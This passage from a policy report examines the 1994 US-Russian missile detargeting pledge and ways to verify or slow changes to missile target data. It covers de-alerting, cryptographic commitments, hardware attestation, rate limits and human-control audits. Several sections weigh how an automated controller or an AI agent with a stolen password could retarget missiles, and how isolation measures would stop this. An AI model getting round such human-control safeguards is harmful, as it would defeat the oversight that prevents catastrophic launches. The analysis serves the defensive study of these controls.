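Blair disputes this for Russian missiles. He writes in his working paper that a missile launched "illicitly or accidentally" without a program would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target. His possible examples of such targets are a Minuteman silo in Montana and command centers in Washington, London, Paris and Beijing. He and his colleagues make the same claim in their article.

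Blair clearly made the claim, but neither text cites a document or a Russian official for it. It is also hard to reconcile with Kozin's statement that Russia would withdraw the flight programs, since a missile cannot return to a target that is no longer stored anywhere. Both could be right if a copy of the programs stayed in the launch equipment and loaded automatically when the missile had no other instructions. Weldon asked the president about this point in his amendment, which suggests that Congress did not have a settled answer.

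How much detargeting helps also depends on the cause of the launch:

| Cause of the launch | Minuteman III | Russian missile, if Blair is right | Russian missile, if Blair is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical fault, with no command from anyone | Ocean | Wartime target | No programmed target |
| A crew acting without authority | Wartime target, if the crew can select it | Wartime target | Wartime target, if the crew can load it |
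| Leaders who believe a false warning | Wartime target | Wartime target | Wartime target |

The pledge reliably protects only against a technical fault, and perhaps only on the American side. The Jamestown Foundation notes that a rogue Russian commander who knew how to launch a missile without permission could probably also re-enter its target. If leaders ordered a launch because of a false warning, loading wartime targets would be part of carrying out the order.

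A false alarm of this kind occurred in January 1995, almost eight months after the detargeting deadline. Russian radar crews reported a scientific rocket launched from Norway as a possible attack, and officers activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Podvig thinks most accounts exaggerate the danger, but the peacetime settings would not have protected anyone if Yeltsin had ordered a launch.

The accident argument is therefore sound but narrow. An ocean target could prevent a catastrophe if a fault launched a Minuteman, and setting one costs almost nothing. Russia gets that benefit from the American settings. Whether Americans get the same benefit from the Russian settings depends on what a Russian missile does when it has no target, which the declaration does not cover.

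### The political value

Critics called the agreement militarily meaningless, and some supporters largely agreed. Kozin accepted that both countries could retarget quickly, but argued that detargeting would still ease the constant psychological pressure and might lead governments to rethink nuclear deterrence. He also hoped that Britain, France and China would join. Other supporters valued the agreement as a sign that relations had improved since the Cold War.

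These hopes had some basis, since Britain and China made similar promises. But the United States and Russia both kept detailed plans for attacking each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* distinguishes between "detargeting", which removes coordinates from missiles, and "nontargeting", which would mean giving up the plans to strike. The United States and Russia agreed only to detarget.

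This distinction has caused confusion. The 1994 agreement did not forbid planning strikes on sites in Russia, but when the Federation proposed a much shorter list of Russian targets for American planners, a senior Russian senator, Vasily Likhachyov, objected that targeting such sites would violate international law. He apparently based this on the agreement, which he said Russia "strictly adheres to".

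The negotiations may have built more trust than the change in target settings did. For 18 months, officers responsible for nuclear strikes on each other's countries discussed how their missiles were aimed. Nobody has measured the effect of those discussions, and relations were already improving when the talks began, so their contribution is unclear.

### Whether the promise still stands

The United States has continued the practice. The Washington Times (2010) reported that, according to officials, American ICBMs were aimed at the open ocean in case of an accidental launch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) confirms the "longstanding practice of open-ocean targeting" for strategic forces from day to day. That wording seems to include Trident missiles, which were supposed to hold no targets in 1994. Either the Navy has changed its practice or the Pentagon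 described it loosely.

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States made the broadest version of the promise on 3 January 2022, when they reaffirmed in the *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022) that none of their nuclear weapons were "targeted at each other or at any other State". Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later. Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have formally withdrawn the 1994 pledge since then, but the declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued in November 2026 does not renew it. It is unknown whether Russia still follows the pledge.

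The pledge has outlasted New START, which was legally binding and included inspections. Its survival is weak evidence that it works, because a government can aim its missiles at another country without withdrawing from a promise that nobody can check.

The Pentagon's 2022 review lists ocean targeting alongside another confidence-building measure, keeping only one warhead on each American ICBM. While inspections continued, Russian officers could check the warheads but not the ocean targets. Yeltsin's 1992 promise shows why this matters. It went unfulfilled for about two years, and the public found out because Russian officials admitted it. A fault or an automated controller could likewise break the current promise by restoring wartime targets without outsiders noticing.

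## Ways to check a change of settings or slow it down

The 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles had no means of enforcement, and most proposals to fix that fall into a few groups. Some would make missiles slower to launch, and others would check the stored data or limit what software can do to it. Others rely on governments telling each other what they are doing. Four questions help to compare them:

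1. What does the measure prove to the other side?
2. What secrets does it expose?
3. How quickly can its owner undo it?
4. What happens if it gives a false alarm?

### Making missiles slower to launch

De-alerting means making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by removing a part. It does not affect the target data, so a crew or an automated controller could still retarget a de-alerted missile. But a wrong target does no harm while the missile cannot fly, and the delay gives people time to find the mistake.

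The simplest method is to use a safety pin to hold open the switch that lets a missile's motors ignite. Blair and colleagues proposed this for Minuteman III missiles in 1997. A maintenance crew would have to enter each silo, remove the pin and close the switch before anyone could launch the missile remotely. The Air Force had already pinned the switches on 450 older Minuteman II missiles in 1991, when it was about to retire them.

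The United States wanted Russia to go further and remove warheads from the missiles it was due to scrap. Russian experts replied that Russia had too little space to store them. They considered blocking the silo lids or removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight. They also considered replacing the pointed nose cones with flat covers, which would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

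In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) objected to nearly all of these ideas.

| Measure | How the owner would undo it | Bailey and Barish's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the ignition switch open | Send a crew into each silo | Takes only hours to undo, and inspectors could not verify it |
| Remove the guidance battery | Put the battery back | The same, and the missile might fail when power returns |
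| Block the silo lid | Bring in a crane or other heavy equipment | Explosives could clear the lid quickly |
| Remove the warheads | Reload them over several weeks | Stored warheads are easier to destroy or steal |

The objection about speed is stronger for one missile than for a whole force. Bailey and Barish themselves say that installing the safety switches on the Minuteman II force took a few days, and removing them would presumably take about as long. With pins in place, the whole force could be retargeted in under ten hours, but most of the missiles might not be able to launch until days later.

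Their objection about verification is harder to answer. A pin sits inside the silo, and an inspector who sees it on Monday cannot know that it is still there on Tuesday. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals for this. One common type is a loop of optical fiber carrying a light signal that stops if someone cuts or opens the loop. The seal could send encrypted reports through a satellite, so the other country could check it every hour without sending anyone. It would reveal almost nothing secret, but it would prove only that nobody had opened one particular box, and Bailey and Barish worry about backup systems that the other country does not know about.

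The absence of warheads is easier to confirm. Satellites could observe the removal work, and the crew could show inspectors an empty front section. Bailey and Barish warn that checking warheads could expose secret designs, but that applies mainly to plans that remove only one type, because inspectors would then have to tell the types apart. They also warn that a country might hide spare warheads and that an attacker could destroy a few crowded storage sites with only a few weapons. Those two risks remain even if every warhead is removed.

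Seals would also give false alarms. If each of 400 seals failed once in ten years, the other country would receive 40 false signals a year, or about one every nine days. It could investigate a single signal calmly, since hundreds of pins would still be in place. By contrast, military personnel have three or four minutes to decide whether an attack warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Many signals at once would be more worrying, because they could mean either that crews were restoring the whole force or just that the satellite relay had broken down.

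### The race to restore alert

The best-known argument against de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Bailey and Barish expect that each government would practice restoring its missiles to alert, fearing that the other could do it faster. In a crisis, both might start restoring them, perhaps skipping safety steps, and the country that finished first could strike the other's missiles before they could be launched.

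Suppose that in such a race country A needs *a* hours to restore its force, country B needs *b* hours, and B starts *d* hours after A. A's lead is then *b* + *d* − *a*. If both need 72 hours and B takes 12 hours to notice, A leads by 12 hours. If both need only 24 hours, the lead is still 12. Slowing both sides equally therefore doesn't shorten the lead, but it leaves more time to talk before either side is ready. To shorten the lead, the countries need similar restoration times and quick detection.

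In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, Karas (2001) sets five tests for any proposal: each side can verify it, both sides need similar times to restore their forces to alert, it is affordable, it does not make the forces easier to destroy, and it does not disrupt treaty negotiations. He found no measure that convincingly met all five. He adds that how strictly to apply the tests depends on how one weighs deterrence against the risks of high alert.

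One reply from supporters of de-alerting is that a lead matters little if the other side can still retaliate. The plan by Blair and colleagues would have left almost 600 American warheads on submarines at sea. American and Russian generals similarly argued that neither country would need to race because both have forces designed to survive a first strike (Common Dreams, 2015). This reply is weaker if the submarines are also slow to launch, and the 1997 plan would have put them on 24 hours' notice. Bailey and Barish objected that this would require a complete redesign of the command system.

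Another reply is that today's forces would also race to raise their readiness in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Report* calls the objection a "straw man" because existing plans already raise readiness in a crisis. Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* goes further, arguing that the present forces are the ones prone to a frantic race and that planners could design de-alerted forces to avoid it. This reply is plausible for bombers and submarines in port, which take time to prepare, but less so for American silo missiles, because nearly all of them are ready every day.

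Supporters also cite past reductions in readiness. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that General Colin Powell warned against taking nuclear weapons off American warships, because reloading them in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he carried out the order to remove them. NATO lengthened the notice for its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire since 1998.

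These cases show that governments can accept slower forces, and the British one involves a strategic weapon that is still in service. But none of them involved silo missiles that the owner meant to keep, and none led to a race that would test the critics' prediction.

Taking missiles off high alert gradually would limit what either side could lose. An international commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed a gradual plan in Global Zero's *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015). According to Global Zero's summary in *Hair-Trigger Alert*, Russia and the United States would take 20 percent of their forces off high alert within a year. If that meant 80 of 400 ICBMs, a rival that returned its own missiles to high alert first would gain an advantage over only those 80.

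Deaile and Mauroni (2015) objected in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* that no nation would let inspectors into its launch centers or submarines. They also think that forces on alert stabilize international relations. They are probably right about access, but this rules out less than they suggest, since seals on silos and satellite images of silo lids do not require anyone to enter a launch control center.

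### A commitment to the target data

None of these physical measures shows whether a missile has a new target, but cryptography comes closer to doing so. A cryptographic commitment, like a sealed envelope, fixes the data without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string or to find two sets of data that produce the same string.

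For one missile, the procedure would go like this:

1. The host country takes the target data, *d*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. It puts both through the hash function, H, to get a string: *c* = H(*r*, *d*).
3. It gives *c* to the other country and keeps *r* and *d* secret.
4. Later it reveals *r* and *d*. The other country puts them through the same function and checks that the result is *c*.

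If the host tried to reveal different data in the last step, the strings would not match.

Without the random number, an inspector could uncover the secret by guessing targets one by one, putting each guess through the public formula and looking for a match. Suppose there are a million plausible aim points, each with a thousand combinations of burst height and timing. A computer that tried a million guesses a second would get through all billion in about 17 minutes. A random number of 256 binary digits multiplies the number of possible guesses by about 10^77, which makes the search infeasible.

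The last step reveals the target. That hardly matters for a point in the open ocean, so commitments suit the 1994 pledge much better than they suit a war plan. For other targets, the host might use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that hidden data meets a condition without revealing the data. The proof could show, for example, that the coordinates lie outside Russia. Participants in the workshops run by Wehsener and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge reviews of AI software, but the study does not work out a design and was not written with missile targets in mind.

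The host could also recompute the string every day with the same random number and send the result. The string would stay the same unless the data changed, and a different string would not reveal what had changed. But many of the changes would come from routine retargeting, and a single corrupted digit in memory would look the same as a new target.

### From the string to the missile

A host could cheat without breaking the mathematics by making the string from a harmless file in an office while the missile held something else. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the data came from the guidance computer itself. Engineers call this attestation. In a typical version, the inspector sends a random number, and the computer returns a hash of that number combined with the contents of its memory. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

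However, the inspector can't check the answer without knowing what the memory should contain, which would reveal the targets. The alternative is a trusted chip that reads the memory and signs the result. The United States would not let Russia attach a chip to a Minuteman guidance computer, and Russia would have little reason to trust an American one.

The two countries could design the chip together and check copies at random. Suppose the host makes 20 and the other side takes five apart. If the host had tampered with ten of them, there is a 98 percent chance that the five would include at least one bad chip, but experts would still have to recognize it. A flaw in the shared design would be in every copy, and random checks would not help if nobody knew what to look for. The chip would also give an attacker a new way into the missile.

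Even a perfect answer would cover only one piece of memory at one moment. An inspector who checked one of a Minuteman's four target sets would learn nothing about the other three, and the crew could switch to one of those in seconds. A second computer with an approved copy might also answer in place of the real one. A sound commitment therefore does not prove that the missile will use the committed data, or that the data will still be there an hour later.

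Inspectors under older treaties avoided this difficulty by measuring physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Trained experts on either side could check the reading themselves. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI systems have no equivalent test. Target data has none either, because it gives off nothing to measure.

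Baker is more hopeful about a related problem, checking how companies use AI chips. He thinks checks built into the hardware could protect secrets, though they need more research. He notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. Russia and the United States could likewise begin with the guidance computer of a retired missile, which holds no live targets. Such a trial would expose few secrets and could show whether the method works at all.

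### Limits built into the control system

A government could also protect itself against its own software in at least three ways, whether or not anyone else can check.

A one-way data link has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, with no path back. If engineers pointed such a link outward from the missile network, an automated controller could read which missiles were out of service and suggest replacements, but it could not send anything to the missiles. A person would have to carry the approved changes across. The direction matters because an inward link would let a bad target through as easily as a good one. Launch control centers would still need some inward path to receive launch orders, and the controller must have no access to it.

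Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association, calls for a similar separation in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He wants AI that supports early warning and launch systems to stay physically disconnected from the authority to launch. An outward link could apply the same idea to targets, but it would not protect against an officer who approves whatever the software suggests.

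Two people could load each target by hand at the silo with a portable device, as teams already do with secret codes. If 20 teams each loaded four missiles a day, retargeting 400 missiles would take five days. An automated controller could not make that change alone.

This is the only one of the three limits that a rival could partly observe, because satellites can see trucks at silos. But trucks also come for repairs and for the annual code change, and their absence would prove little unless the rival knew that the missiles could no longer be retargeted remotely. The owner would also lose the benefits of quick retargeting, such as covering the targets of missiles that an attack had destroyed.

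A separate device with its own clock could count changes of settings and block any above a set number per hour. The table is based on the assumption that officers discover a fault and stop it after six hours.

| Limit for the whole force | Time to change 400 missiles | Missiles changed in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (ten hours for the force) | 10 hours | 240 |
| Four an hour | About 4 days | 24 |
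| One an hour | About 17 days | 6 |

Even the strictest limit in the table would allow about 720 changes a month, enough for normal maintenance. Engineers could enforce a national limit without connecting the nine squadrons by giving each squadron its own allowance. Under a national limit of four changes an hour, each squadron could make one change every two and a quarter hours. The device would also have to count switches between stored targets, or a faulty controller could retarget the whole force in seconds without exceeding the limit.

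A limit on the rate of changes only helps if someone is monitoring the changes, because at one an hour, an unnoticed error would still reach every missile in 17 days. Commanders would also want a way to lift the limit in wartime. If lifting it required two people with physical keys, an AI agent with a stolen password could not do it. But commanders would be most likely to lift the limit in a crisis, when a mistaken change would be most dangerous.

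A rival could not confirm the one-way link or the hourly limit without examining the equipment, and an inspector who traced every cable in a launch control center would learn a lot about how to attack the center. The owner could also reconnect a cable or reset the counter soon after the visit. The measures are still worth having without verification, because they make an accident less likely and can slow how quickly two automated planners react to each other.

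### Notifications and hotlines

Governments could also announce changes before they make them. Bailey and Barish preferred this kind of measure to de-alerting. They suggested advance notice of exercises, satellite launches and movements of bombers, submarines and mobile missiles, along with a direct line between top commanders at key command sites. These measures would not delay a missile launch. Bailey and Barish thought most of them could be verified, because satellites can show whether an announced movement took place.

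A notice about target data would be different. The United States could tell Russia that it would update the settings of all its ICBMs on a certain Monday. The notice would reveal little beyond the date, but Russia could not check what the update contained, and a government preparing an attack could send the same one.

Notices that make routine changes less alarming would also make a fault more alarming, because nobody can announce a fault in advance. In the earlier example, a state in a crisis detected a force-wide change and put the probability of an attack at 31 percent. Suppose governments announce all routine changes, which cuts the share of weeks with an innocent but unannounced change from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If a real attacker would give no notice, an unannounced change would then raise the probability to 82 percent.

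They would therefore work best alongside a quick way to explain mistakes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. That duty would not cover a batch of wrong targets, although governments could extend it. Wehsener and colleagues also recommend better crisis lines and stress that these must be reliable and secure. The lines would also depend on the other side answering, and Beijing has not always answered hotline calls.

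The same study recommends shared definitions and standards. Technical experts at its workshops thought countries could agree on common tests for AI without revealing secret methods. Others warned that sharing too much about testing could help an adversary improve its own systems. For targeting, an investigator should be able to apply a useful definition to records, such as a rule that a named officer must approve each missile's new target.

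Giving up plans to launch on warning is one political measure that needs no checking. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues that a government that does this benefits whatever its rival does, because it is less likely to start a war by mistake. The policy would also make a rival's change of targets less urgent, since leaders who intend to wait for proof of an attack have less reason to act on a change they cannot explain. The government would benefit even if its rival doubted the policy, but could reverse the policy in a moment.

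### Checking that people stay in control

Proposals for verifying human control have so far relied mostly on what governments report about themselves. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems and on their safeguards. The United States would have something to report, since the head of Strategic Command, whom Kimball quotes, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now integral to the command's mission. The UN resolution of December 2025, in the passage Kimball quotes, also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep command systems with AI under human control, which is milder than a ban.

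The Arms Control Association would add independent audits. An auditor could examine approval records, interview crews and test whether the software can load a target without permission. This would be much better evidence than a government's own statement. But the auditor would see some of a country's most secret equipment, so governments might accept only auditors from their own country. A rival would have little reason to believe those auditors.

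Kimball also proposes a rule that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans or support adaptive targeting during a war, uses that most official promises leave out. Compliance would be almost impossible to check from outside, because a target's coordinates are the same whether software or an analyst chose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

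Reports on alert levels would be easier to check. A working paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference (2015) asked for annual reports on how quickly nuclear weapons could be ready for use, and for a list of ways to lower that readiness. Satellites and inspectors could confirm parts of such a report, such as the removal of warheads, but not who had chosen the targets.

### Cutting the missiles instead

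Governments could also accept that they cannot check target data, and instead reduce the number of weapons that can be retargeted. Cuts do well on all four questions. Satellites and inspectors can confirm that a silo is gone, the owner reveals few secrets, rebuilding takes years, and nobody is likely to mistake a filled-in silo for one that holds a missile.

Global Zero's *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Strategy, Force Structure and Posture* (2012), from another commission under Cartwright, proposed eliminating all American ICBMs. According to Truthout, the plan would leave 900 nuclear weapons, half in reserve. Of the 450 deployed, 360 would be on submarines and 90 on bombers. *Senate Hearing 112-813* includes the commission's case for giving up the land-based missiles. The U.S. government did not adopt the plan.

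Without ICBMs, a president would have less reason to launch early, because there would be no silo missiles to lose, and there would be none for an automated controller to retarget. But the problem of unseen settings would move to the submarines, because American submarine warheads can now destroy hard targets and could still threaten an opponent's silos. In the earlier example of 300 silos and a kill probability of 0.8, an attack with all 360 submarine warheads would leave about 50 silos standing, compared with 44 after an attack by 400 ICBMs.

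Bailey and Barish give a military reason to keep the ICBMs. An attacker has to use a large share of its warheads to destroy hundreds of silos. Without the silos, it could concentrate on a few bomber bases, ports and command posts. This is a real advantage, although it depends on giving the other side hundreds of targets.

A more fundamental change would be for both countries to give up their silo missiles. Submarines at sea have no fixed coordinates, so loading new target data could not threaten most of the remaining forces. Russia and China would have to agree, and both have invested heavily in land-based missiles.

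Kimball suggests freezing the number of strategic launchers as a smaller first step. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China including empty silos, and 96 for Britain and France together. Countries could check a freeze mainly with their own satellites. A freeze would limit how bad a target list could get, but every existing missile would remain as easy to retarget.

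Physical de-alerting becomes much easier to accept when governments agree to cuts. Karas found that several measures looked promising for missiles already due for elimination, because their owner no longer needed to be able to restore them. In 1991, for example, the pins in the Minuteman II silos kept the missiles from launching while the Air Force prepared to remove them. The Air Force destroyed the last of the silos in 1997.
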